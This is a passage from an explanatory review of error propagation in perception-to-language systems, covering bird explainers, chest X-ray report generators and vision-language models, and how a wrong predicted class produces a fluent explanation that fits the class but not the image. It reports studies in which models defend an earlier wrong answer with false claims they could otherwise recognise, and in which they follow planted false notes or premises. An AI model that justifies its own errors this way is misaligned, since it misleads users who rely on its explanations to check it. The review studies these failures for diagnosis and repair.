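# Error propagation in jointly trained perception-to-language systems: how a wrong class leads to a consistent wrong explanation

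## Perception-to-language systems and what their explanations can get wrong

A perception-to-language system identifies what an image shows and puts the result into words. Early systems paired an image classifier, a network that picks one label from a fixed list, with a separate text generator. Most current ones are vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Both kinds can name the species of a bird and give a reason for the name. People want the reason partly to check the name, but when the name is wrong, the reason often still supports it, fluently and in detail.

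In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) gave their text generator a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting". To explain the label, the generator produced the sentence "this is a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", which correctly describes a male painted bunting but names two features that the swallow in the photograph didn't have.

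The researchers swapped that label on purpose, but models also make this kind of mistake on their own. In *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark of insect photographs, a model wrongly assigned one specimen to the moth genus *Ponometia*. Its explanation described colour zones and a resemblance to bird droppings, but according to an expert, nobody could know those features from the image.

A model's error rate depends on how hard the naming task is. On a standard set of 200 bird species, *DiVE-k* (Kumar, Sadhu and Nevatia, 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini was 76.3% accurate on one half of the species and 64.7% on the other. With 3,442 species, *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 got 10.4% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%. These three models date from 2025, but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still did poorly in November 2026, when *How Finely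 Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them with up to 38 billion parameters. On average they gave the right scientific name for 12% of images, and the best model did so for 27%.

In one test in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), about 90% of the models' wrong answers named a real species. The models also identified the correct order (the rank that contains, say, all owls) 77 to 80% of the time, but the exact species only 37 to 44% of the time. Both results make a wrong explanation easier to write, because a real species has a known appearance to describe, and a close relative shares some of that appearance with the animal in the photograph.

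### Notation and three designs

Let x be the image, y its true class, ŷ the class the system predicts, and e the explanation. In the swallow example, y is cliff swallow, ŷ is painted bunting, and e is the sentence about the red belly. ŷ is also called the *upstream class*, whether it is right or wrong, because the recognition stage determines it before or while the text generator writes e.

Designs differ in what the text generator receives. In the simplest design, it receives only the predicted label ŷ and draws the explanation e from p(e | ŷ), so the image affects the explanation only through that label. All photographs with the same predicted label get explanations drawn from the same distribution. An explanation can still be true of a particular photograph, but only when the bird happens to look typical of its predicted label.

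A second design also receives the image and samples the explanation from p(e | ŷ, x). In principle, the image could then keep the explanation from following a wrong label. Access to the image does not guarantee this, however, because a generator of this design produced the bunting sentence.

Explanations also depend on the form in which the language model receives visual information. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of input to GPT-2, a 2019 language model: an object detector's output as words, such as "food" or "table", and numerical features of the image regions themselves. They warned that using object words is prone to propagate errors from the vision model. On one question-answering dataset, human judges found that the rationale supported the answer 59% of the time with region features and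 54% with object words, but on another the figures were 47% and 55%. The researchers supplied correct answers throughout, so these scores are little evidence of how much a wrong detection affects the answer and its explanation.

The third design is a single model that writes both ŷ and e. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, describe such a *self-rationalising model* as one network that outputs the label and the rationale as a single sequence. Either can come first. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, distinguish the two orders, which in the notation above are:

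- answer first: p(ŷ, e | x) = p(ŷ | x) · p(e | ŷ, x)
- explanation first: p(ŷ, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(ŷ | e, x)

The answer-first line contains the same factor, p(e | ŷ, x), as the second design, so the explanation e depends on a class the model has already predicted. In the explanation-first order, a misread detail in e can instead lead to the wrong class.

Rayeed and colleagues suggest that the class a model assigns to an image can shape its description even when the question is only about a body part. A model may classify a bird as "Cardinal" from a coarse look and then answer that the wing is red. They offer this as a possible explanation for their results but did not test it.

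### How the parts learn

The design fixes what information reaches the text generator. It leaves open whose mistakes change which part of the system during training.

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A loss function scores how bad the output is, and the gradient measures how quickly the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A system trains *end to end* when the gradient of the final loss reaches back to the layers that process the pixels. If engineers freeze the recognition stage, its weights don't change, however bad the generated text is.

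Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three training regimes on a set of 11,788 bird photographs. The first stage of their model predicted attributes such as wing colour, and the second predicted the species from those attributes. The same regimes apply to an explanation system, which outputs text instead of a species label.

| Regime | What the second stage learns from | Does its loss change the first stage? | Species error |
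|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True attributes | No | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished first stage | No | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of a first stage that is still learning | Yes | 19.9% |

An ordinary end-to-end network with no attribute loss had an error of 17.5%, so joint training closed most of the gap.

Now put an explainer in the second stage. Under independent training it learns from true classes, and it receives a wrong ŷ for the first time once the system is in use. No training example pairs a photograph of a swallow with the word "bunting". Under sequential training the explainer does receive the recogniser's mistakes, at least those that the recogniser makes on the training images, but it cannot alter the recogniser. Separately trained stages of either sort form a *cascade*. *Joint training* instead minimises one sum over all the training examples i:

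L = Σᵢ [ L_text(eᵢ) + λ · L_class(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The first term penalises departures from a reference explanation, the second penalises wrong classes, and the positive number λ weights the second term. In the corresponding formula of Koh and colleagues, a very large λ approaches sequential training, while a λ near zero means the first stage is trained almost entirely to improve the final output. They used 0.01 for the bird dataset.

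Picking the top-scoring class blocks useful gradients, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the pick unchanged and the slope is then zero. Koh and colleagues therefore connected their second stage to the raw scores. A self-rationalising model has another link between the tasks, since the same weights produce ŷ and e, and the loss on either one changes those weights.

Papers do not always use "joint" in this sense. Hendricks and colleagues called their model joint, although they used an already trained classifier and trained only the explanation network.

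### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation e is *grounded* if its claims are true of the actual image x. It is *self-consistent* if it supports the class ŷ that the system predicted. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and *faithful to the model* if it accurately describes what led the model to ŷ. None of these definitions involves comparing e with the true class y.

The best-established distinction is between plausible and faithful explanations. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits it to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, and repeats Lipton's 2018 warning that optimising explanations for human approval can hide a flawed decision process.

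The swallow photograph shows that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. The sentence about the red belly and blue head is self-consistent but ungrounded. It is plausible to someone who knows buntings and cannot see the photograph, but absurd to someone who can. We cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it is faithful, because that depends on facts about the network. If a red flower stood behind the bird and the recogniser treated it as part of the belly, "It has a red belly" would be an accurate account of the decision but false of the bird.

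An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. "It has a brown wing and a white breast" would be grounded but would not support the label "painted bunting". "There is a feeder in the corner" could be both grounded and faithful if the network had learned to associate feeders with buntings, but few birdwatchers would accept it as a reason. "It is a painted bunting because it is a painted bunting" would persuade nobody, yet it is completely self-consistent, and Chan and colleagues put rationales that merely repeat the label at the top of their consistency scale.

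A model can also write a true, grounded statement without using the part of the image that the statement describes. For example, it may correctly identify a cardinal and then write "red wings" because cardinals usually have them.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) point out in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* that faithfulness is harder to achieve than plausibility. Fluent text tends to be convincing whatever produced it. Their explainer finds the neurons that most influenced a classifier's decision, labels each with a short phrase for the pattern it detects, and uses a language model to turn the phrases into a paragraph. The classifier in their experiments was right on only 41.4% of the validation images, so a perfectly faithful explainer would mostly describe how mistakes came about, which is useful to an engineer but less so to someone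 who wants to know what is in the picture.

Another approach treats a model's explanation as a hypothesis about what caused its answer. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited the image details that the explanation cited and checked whether the answer and explanation changed accordingly. They found substantial faithfulness gaps across 120 examples and several models.

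Terminology varies between papers. He and colleagues write of explanations that are faithful to the visual context, which is groundedness in the terms above. *CAuSE* (2025) counts "yes because it is black and white" as faithful since it retains the classifier's output, which is closer to self-consistency. Marasović and colleagues use "visual plausibility" for how well a rationale supports the answer in the context of the image, which combines self-consistency with fit to the image.

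### Four outcomes

The class can be right or wrong and the explanation grounded or not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Explanation grounded | Explanation not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Class right** | A swallow labelled "cliff swallow", with the brown wing and white breast that the photograph shows | A woodpecker labelled "downy woodpecker", with a red spot on the head that this one lacks |
| **Class wrong** | A swallow labelled "painted bunting", with a brown wing and a white breast | A swallow labelled "painted bunting", with a red belly and a blue head: **the consistent wrong explanation** |

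The woodpecker example is a real one, from the label-only generator that Hendricks and colleagues built for comparison. Better recognition alone would not remove such errors. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on general benchmarks do not always produce fewer hallucinations (content that the input does not support). In its standard test, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 27.7%, slightly higher than the older GPT-5.1's 25.8%.

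A different problem arises when the class is wrong but the explanation is grounded in the image. Kumar and colleagues show a least flycatcher that a model labeled "Great Crested Flycatcher", with a rationale they describe as broad and non-discriminative. Features that many flycatchers share can match the photograph without distinguishing the two species, so checking such a rationale against the photograph would not reveal the wrong label.

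In a consistent wrong explanation, the system predicts the wrong class and writes text that fits that class but not the image. This agreement between class and text makes the error harder to notice. If the system wrote "painted bunting" and then described a brown and white bird, the mismatch would warn an attentive reader.

He and colleagues describe a vision-language model that was asked what time of day a photograph showed. The right answer was afternoon, but the model answered "Noon" and cited a clock on the building and shadows suggesting that the sun was at its peak. The explanation scored 0.98 out of 1 on an automatic test of whether it supported the answer. A second test, which checked the visual details one by one against the image, confirmed only half of them. The building did have a clock, but the explanation never mentioned the time on it.

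## How a wrong class label produces a matching explanation

The painted bunting sentence came from a system with few parts, so we can follow a wrong label through it. Hendricks and colleagues built the system on photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph came with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird, not to argue for a species. The system turns a description into an explanation by printing the predicted class and the word "because" in front of it, whether or not the description affected the classification.

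### From photograph to sentence

The classifier that names the species was 84% accurate, so roughly one photograph in six starts with a wrong label. The classifier's second-to-last layer also supplies 8,192 numbers that summarise the image.

The system then represents the class as a vector, or list of numbers. To make this vector, the researchers trained a language model to write sentences about the photographs and averaged its internal state over the training sentences for each species. The vector for "painted bunting" therefore summarises how people describe painted buntings, including their colours.

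The text generator writes one word at a time using two stacked LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that carries a memory from each word to the next. The first LSTM takes the previous word as input. The second combines the first's output with the image features and the class vector, and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The system samples a word, feeds it back in, and repeats until it samples an end marker.

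The image and the class both affect the probability of a colour word, as Hendricks and colleagues intended. In their example, a generator that has only the image may mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow, and the species can show which is more likely.

### Why training ties the text to the class

The training objective has two terms. The relevance loss measures how well the generator predicts the sentences that people wrote:

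L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, x, y)

N is the number of sentences in a training batch, and w₀ to wₜ are the words so far. The paper omits the minus sign from the formula, but minimising the loss requires one. The loss falls when the generator gives a high probability to the next word in the human sentence.

The formula uses the true class y, not the predicted class ŷ. The label is always right during training, so it is a reliable clue. If the label is "painted bunting", "red" is a good guess for the belly color even without the image. Like any explainer trained only on true classes, the generator has no training examples in which it should overrule the label.

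The second term rewards sentences that identify the species:

minimise L_R − λ · E[R(e)], where R(e) = p(y | e)

E[…] is the average over sentences e that the generator samples, and λ sets the weight of the reward. A separate network computes p(y | e) by estimating which species the generated sentence describes. Sampling words blocks the gradient, so the researchers used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each sampled sentence in proportion to its reward.

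The reward is based on p(y | e), which is computed without the image x. Female painted buntings are green, but for a photograph of one, the words "red belly and blue head" could earn a higher reward than an accurate description. Only the relevance loss pushes the model toward the accurate description.

The reward had a large effect. The sentence-reading network identified the right species for 22% of human-written sentences it had not seen before, against 0.5% expected from random guessing, and for 59% of the full system's sentences. The generated sentences were more typical of their species than the human-written ones, although the generator's training reward came from this same network.

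To separate the contributions, Hendricks and colleagues compared five versions of the generator.

| Version | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (1–200) | Expert rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image only | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and label, no reward | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image and reward, no label | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
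| Image, label and reward | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

METEOR and CIDEr measure how closely a sentence matches what people wrote about the same photograph. Class similarity measures how closely it matches everything people wrote about the species. Class rank is the position of the right species when all 200 are sorted by that similarity. For the last column, two experienced birdwatchers ranked the five versions on 91 photographs. Lower is better in both rank columns.

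The full system did best on every measure. But the label-only version, which never receives the photograph, matched the human descriptions of individual photographs slightly better than the image-only version did. For this dataset and these image features, the species name was at least as good a guide as the picture to what people would write. The birdwatchers also preferred all three versions with the label to the two without it. Both results suggest that relying on the label is sensible as long as it is usually right, but the averages in the table show little about what happens when it is wrong.

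### The class swap test

To find out, one can keep the photograph fixed, change the class given to the generator, and see whether the text follows the class or the image. This is the *class swap test*. Hendricks and colleagues ran it on three photographs with three labels each, and the generator mentioned these features:

| Photograph | Label "Baltimore oriole" | Label "cliff swallow" | Label "painted bunting" |
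|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore oriole | Black head, orange body, black wings and tail | Black crown, black throat, white belly | Red belly, green head, yellow throat |
| Cliff swallow | Black head, small beak | Black crown, brown wing, white breast | Red belly, blue head |
| Painted bunting | Orange, black head, small orange beak | Black, red throat, white belly | Red belly, green head, yellow throat |

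In each row, the bird is the same, but the colours in its description change with the label. The label alone does not decide the text, because the three entries in a column are not identical. The description of the swallow labelled as an oriole mentions no orange, and the description of the bunting labelled as a swallow still mentions some red.

The "painted bunting" label affects the explanations most. Hendricks and colleagues take the red and yellow in the oriole's sentence as a sign that the image had some influence, because those colors are close to the bird's real yellow-orange. This is weak evidence, since the real bunting got exactly the same sentence, including the green head. The swallow supports their conclusion better because it got a different sentence from the other two birds under the same label. The image changed the text, but the swallow's sentence still included a red belly.

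Nine sentences about three chosen photographs can show that a label can override the image, but not how often this happens. Hendricks and two of the same co-authors later added a "phrase critic" (2018), a second model that scores how well each phrase fits the image.

### The same thing in odds

The predicted class and the image can favour different descriptions. Suppose the generator is about to describe a swallow's belly, and the visual evidence favours "not red" by 4 to 1. The classifier has wrongly chosen "painted bunting", and in the training sentences for that class, red bellies outnumber others 9 to 1.

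If the two sources of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds:

odds of red = (9/1) × (1/4) = 9/4

Suppose the wrong class gives "red" odds of 9 to 1, and the evidence from the image multiplies those odds by 1/4. The odds become 9/4, a probability of 9/13, or 69%, so the generator will probably write "red" even though the image is evidence against it. With the right class, which gives "red" odds of 1 to 19, the same evidence lowers the odds to (1/19) × (1/4) = 1/76, and the generator writes "red" about 1% of the time. With no class and even starting odds, it would write "red" 20% of the time.

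Now suppose the bird really is a male painted bunting, but it sits in deep shade and its belly looks brown. The visual evidence is again 4 to 1 against red and the class is again 9 to 1 in favour, so the system still writes "red" with probability 69%, but this time "red" is correct. The class has corrected a perceptual mistake, as Hendricks and colleagues hoped it would with the red eye. Removing the influence of the class would therefore also remove some details that are now right because of it.

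Training pushes a real generator towards the same answer, although the generator doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. The relevance loss is lowest when the generator's probabilities match how often people used each word, given the image and the true class. In effect, a generator given the label "painted bunting" learns to predict what someone would write about the picture if it showed a painted bunting. When the bird is actually a swallow, "red" can still be a reasonable prediction under that false assumption.

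Some of the error comes from passing on a single label. Suppose that, based on the rest of the bird, the classifier is only 60% confident in "painted bunting" and gives "cliff swallow" the other 40%. Before the system looks at the belly, the probability that it is red is then 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%. The same visual evidence lowers this to 24%. The system instead outputs "red" 69% of the time because the classifier passed on "painted bunting" as though it were certain.

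### When the generator receives only the label

In the simplest design from the previous section, where the image never reaches the generator, the text can tell us nothing more about the photograph once we know ŷ. Information theory writes this as

I(x; e | ŷ) = 0

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another when the third is known. It follows that I(x; e) ≤ I(x; ŷ). With 200 species, a label holds at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and no explanation computed from it can reveal more than that about the image, however long and detailed the text is.

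Readers can't use the explanation to check the label, because the explanation depends only on the label. If 30% of the system's "painted bunting" labels are wrong, the error rate among photographs with that label is still 30%, no matter which sentence the generator produces or how vivid it is.

The woodpecker sentence in the previous section came from such a generator. Someone with the photograph could notice that the red spot was missing, but they could have noticed this just as easily by comparing the photograph with a field guide entry for the species.

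Once the generator also receives x, I(x; e | ŷ) can be greater than zero, and training determines how large it becomes.

### Predicted findings in chest X-ray reports

Recent chest X-ray systems use the same arrangement to generate radiology reports. An X-ray can show several conditions at once, so the upstream class ŷ is a list of findings instead of a single species.

*PromptMRG* (Jin, Che and colleagues, 2023) gives its report generator an explicit list of predicted findings. A classification branch assigns each of 18 conditions to one of four states: positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Each state has its own special token, a unit that the text generator treats like a word. The generator receives the 18 tokens as a prompt and writes the report from them and the image features.

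The researchers used CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from text, to compare each generated report with the radiologist's. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are right) with recall (the share of true findings that are reported) and has a maximum of 1. The generator scored 0.370 without prompts, 0.451 with the tokens, and 0.446 with plain words such as "Pneumonia: Positive".

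Jin and colleagues also tried a prompt made from the features that the classification branch uses to reach its decision. These features contain at least as much information as the decision, but the score was 0.357, slightly worse than with no prompt. The generator seems able to use the decision but not the features behind it. Relying on the decision helps when it is correct, but it also means that much of the classifier's uncertainty is lost before it reaches the generator, as in the 60/40 example.

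The attention weights, which indicate how strongly the generator draws on each input as it writes a word, are consistent with this. At certain words, the token for the relevant disease received far more weight than the other tokens. In one example, the generated report wrongly included pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) and described them as small and unchanged since the previous X-ray. This error may not have come from the prompt, however, because the version without prompts also reported effusions for this patient.

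The design was still in use in July 2026. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes a system that keeps the classifier frozen and writes the names of positive findings, such as "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), into a large language model's prompt.

Tang, Sima and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Graph-Augmented Topological Internalization with Dual-Stream Classifiers for Medical Report Generation* that the accuracy of the upstream diagnosis limits reports of this kind. They therefore designed their classifier to raise fewer false alarms, although this lowers recall somewhat. Their system also uses features from the diagnosis branch to decide which regions of the X-ray the generator should concentrate on. This is meant to reduce hallucination and may well do so when the diagnosis is right, but a wrong diagnosis could bias the visual evidence too. In the odds example, the class would then change both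 numbers in the multiplication. A second path that keeps the whole image available should limit this effect.

### Explaining a diagnosis

Radiology reports list findings but don't always give reasons for them. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) set out to generate those reasons. They used phrases such as "compatible with" to search more than 200,000 radiology reports for sentences in which an observation supports a diagnosis. The resulting dataset, MIMIC-NLE, has 38,003 explanations. According to *WeNLEX* (2026), its researchers knew of no other such dataset for chest X-ray classification as of March 2026.

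In Kayser and colleagues' models, a classifier rates each of ten conditions as negative, uncertain or positive. For each condition rated uncertain or positive, the explainer receives the image representation, all ten ratings and the condition's name, and writes an explanation for that condition. If the classifier wrongly reports pneumonia, the explainer receives "pneumonia" as the condition to explain.

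Three choices leave this case out of both training and testing:

- During training the explainer receives the true conditions, so it never has to deal with a false one.
- The dataset covers only positive and uncertain findings. It contains no examples in which the right response is that the image does not support the diagnosis.
- The automatic scores count only explanations of correctly predicted conditions, between 490 and 560 of them depending on the model.

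The researchers made these choices because radiologists seldom explain why a condition is absent, and there is no reference explanation for a diagnosis that nobody made. But the published scores, such as the 75 to 78% of explanations that cited the same evidence as the radiologist, don't measure how the models explain wrong diagnoses. They may also overstate how well the models explain correct ones. Most of the evidence labels were "Lung Opacity", an area that looks whiter than it should, so a generic sentence about an opacity often counted as a match.

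### How much of the error reaches the report

The most direct way to measure how much an explanation inherits errors from the predicted findings is to replace those findings with true ones and change nothing else. Fan, Wang and colleagues did this in November 2026, in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, with a system that turns predicted findings into prompt tokens, as Jin and colleagues' model does. The system's F1 was 0.483 on its home benchmark but only 0.071 on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China.

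| 22 external examinations | Predicted findings | True findings |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.071 | 0.462 |
| Hallucination rate | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| Reports with at least one false finding | 41% | 23% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

The report improved greatly when the findings in the prompt were right, although the image and the generator were unchanged. Fan and colleagues took the true findings from the same reference reports they used for scoring, so 0.462 is an upper bound that a hospital could not obtain. This overlap is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether the text follows the prompt. Still, the cohort is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from 0 to 0.155.

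The generator also scored well below perfect when given true findings, so it did not simply copy its prompt. RadGraph F1, which compares detailed statements and the relations between them, hardly changed, so correct findings made the reports more accurate about which conditions were present but did little to improve the details about them.

Label errors can also do harm during training. *CliQ-RRG* (2026) corrupted a growing share of the disease labels that its model learned from. With 20% of the labels corrupted, two measures of text quality fell by about 11% and 10%, and with 30% they fell further. This is evidence that bad labels make a worse generator, but it doesn't show how a single wrong finding affects a report.

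The first stage's omissions also carry over to the report. *Decompose and Describe* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for three-dimensional CT scans to list the positive findings and then write the report, with the scan available throughout. The list contained 48.1% of the true findings and the report 47.3%. The report stage could have used the scan to add missed findings, but on balance it added none. These are totals, so a few additions and omissions may have cancelled out.

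The model's attention suggests why. It gave 14.4% of its attention to the scan while listing findings, but while writing the report it gave only about as much as an ordinary report generator (5.0%). Listing the findings first still clearly improved results, since the ordinary generator found only 22.2% of them. Again, the dependence that passes on errors also makes the system better on average.

A generated report doesn't always repeat an earlier error. In an example from *A Chain of Diagnosis Framework for Accurate and Explainable Radiology Report Generation* (2025), the model first answered a series of questions about the X-ray and initially put a pleural effusion in the wrong place, but the final report gave the right location. Although this is one hand-picked case, it shows that a generator with access to the image can sometimes correct an earlier mistake.

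### Class swaps with current models

General vision-language models have no separate classifier, but they often receive an earlier opinion as text. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the equivalent of a class swap. They kept the X-ray fixed and attached a preliminary note that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a different but plausible finding. The models had to choose one of 12 labels.

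When a model had answered correctly from the image alone, adding the false note changed its answer in 78.1% of cases on average, and 85.3% of the changed answers were the planted finding. Misleading images also changed answers, but across all misleading conditions, only 17.6% of the changes they caused were to the planted finding, compared with 74.6% of those caused by text. Lee and colleagues caution that their misleading images may simply have been weaker hints.

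Accuracy over all 240 cases shows both sides of the odds example, averaging about 24% with the image alone, 66% with a true note and 9% with a false one. The models were poor at reading these X-rays, so their visual evidence was weak and a confident note easily outweighed it. Some of their correct image-only answers were probably lucky guesses. The test also required a single letter, with no option to abstain and no room for an explanation, so it measures how text affects the upstream class, not what a model would then write about it.

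Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, ran the reverse experiment, keeping the text fixed and swapping the X-ray, usually for another one of the same patient. MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model, answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 cases. The swap changed 20.94% of its answers when it had only the image, but 4.26% when it also had the original radiology report. Three other models showed the same pattern.

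A low figure here isn't necessarily a mistake. The report came from a radiologist and already answered many of the questions, so a model could reasonably give it priority. But the experiment does establish that a written account makes the answer much less sensitive to the image. That sensitivity rose again when the researchers blocked the model's access to the report text from its early layers onward, but not when they blocked access only from layer 32 of 62 onward.

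Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also gave MedGemma a warning that the report might be wrong or might not describe the image. In a version of the test with one question per case, the swap changed 1.50% of answers with the warning and 1.22% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, Lee and colleagues found in a small pilot with GPT-5.5 that misleading text changed fewer answers when the prompt mentioned possible conflicts between text and image.

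## How a single model builds on its own early misreading

In the systems of the previous section, the text generator received a wrong class through a classifier's label or a planted note. A self-rationalising model produces the class itself, and whatever it writes first, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for everything it writes next.

### One word at a time

A language model writes one word at a time, so the explanation's factor in the answer-first formula splits further, into one factor for each word:

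p(ŷ, e | x) = p(ŷ | x) · p(e | x, ŷ) = p(ŷ | x) · Πₜ p(wₜ | x, ŷ, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the explanation, and Πₜ multiplies their probabilities together. Every factor depends on both ŷ and the image x, and because x is included, the model could still describe the swallow correctly at each new word. But it cannot delete "painted bunting" once it has written it. It can only agree with that answer or openly contradict it, and the explanations it learned from rarely contradict the answers they explain. Earlier words in the explanation also affect later ones, so "red belly" makes "blue head" more likely.

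If the explanation comes first, the formula becomes

p(e, ŷ | x) = Πₜ p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) · p(ŷ | x, e)

A single model is not given a class to justify, but a detail it misreads can shape the rest of what it writes in the same way. Suppose that, from the rest of the bird, a model would give "painted bunting" 60% and "cliff swallow" 40%, as in the earlier example. It then misreads a shadow and writes "red belly". Descriptions mention a red belly for 90% of buntings and 5% of swallows. If the model treats its own words as an observation, the odds become (60/40) × (90/5) = 27 to 1 in favor of the bunting, or 96%. The doubt about the belly is lost because the text contains the word "red" but not how unsure the model was when it chose it.

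In probability theory, it makes no difference whether the class or the explanation comes first. Multiplying the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first yields the same joint probability in either order, so a perfectly coherent model would produce each pair of class and explanation equally often either way. Real models learn these probabilities from examples, which doesn't guarantee that the two products will be equal.

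### Snowballing in text and in images

The first evidence came from language models tested on text alone. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%. The models therefore made most of these false claims because they had already given an answer that needed support, not because they lacked the relevant knowledge. The paper calls this *hallucination snowballing*, in which an early mistake leads to further ones that the model would not otherwise make.

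Applying that definition involves comparing what the model did with what it would have done without the first mistake. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with images in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. In a preliminary test, they asked three models, including GPT-4V, to describe an image. When a description contained a false detail, they asked the model about that detail, once in the same conversation and once outside it. For the questions that a model could answer correctly outside the conversation, more than 59% of the answers within it repeated the false detail.

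For their main benchmark, Zhong and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so every model received the same ones. For each of 4,973 questions about photographs, they had ChatGPT write an image description that supported a wrong answer. This description appeared in the conversation as the reply to an earlier request. One control version of the conversation used a correct description instead, and another used an irrelevant question and answer.

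| What came before the question | LLaVA-1.5-7B accuracy | CogVLM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.24% | 75.17% |
| An irrelevant exchange | 65.35% | 74.68% |
| A correct description | 89.28% | 93.20% |
| A description with the false detail | 14.96% | 2.63% |

The irrelevant exchange lowered accuracy only slightly, so the longer conversation did not cause the large drop. The correct description helped a lot, but after a false one, CogVLM, the better of the two models at answering from the image, was almost never right. The radiology prompts involved the same trade-off.

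The models' answers nearly always followed the description when it included an object that wasn't in the picture, but did so less often when it misstated how objects relate to each other. A larger language model did not help much, as the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 14.74%. GPT-4V was much more robust. Its score fell only from 60.49% to 52.00%, and some of its replies pointed out the error in the earlier description.

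### Six turns of conversation

Two turns are too few to show whether an error grows. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, therefore built 4,992 dialogues of six turns each and tested eleven models on 2,000 of them. The questions follow a fixed plan:

1. Ask about something basic, such as what an object is or how many there are.
2. Ask about a finer attribute or a spatial relation.
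3. Ask a question that presupposes something false, for example why an absent object is running.
4. Refer back to the false detail with a word like "it" or "they".
5. Ask for a conclusion that depends on the false detail.
6. Tell the model to look closely at the image again.

In turns 3 to 5, a correct answer has to reject the false premise. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades correlated at above 0.85 with those of three human experts. These are the accuracies, in percent, for eight of the models:

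| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.30 | 26.95 | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 33.30 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 68.25 | 42.20 | 32.60 | 23.30 | 10.35 | 75.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
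| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60 | 37.80 | 69.25 | 63.95 | 62.55 | 78.25 |

LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, accepted the false premise almost every time. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected the premise in 57% of dialogues when it first came up, but two turns later the model was right in only 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell in much the same way.

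Snowballing is not inevitable. Kimi K2.5 did as well at turn 5 as at turn 1, and Seed-1.6 lost only three points. But even these two got turns 3, 4 and 5 all right in fewer than half of dialogues, 41.70% for Seed-1.6 and 36.95% for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 did so in 23.25%, and none of the other eight models reached 5%.

All eleven models improved at turn 6. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the visual information was still there and that the accumulated text had suppressed it. That is plausible, and both their proposed repair, CAVR, and the earlier Residual Visual Decoding of Zhong and colleagues are based on this idea. But the size of the recovery is hard to interpret. Nine of the eleven models did better at turn 6 than at turn 1, when the conversation had no history, so probably either the last question was easier or the instruction to look again gave a hint. The drop from turn 1 to turn 2 is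 also hard to interpret, because turn 2 asks about finer details.

The false premise was also planted in every dialogue, so these figures are not a natural error rate. The chance that a model misreads something and then builds on it is a product:

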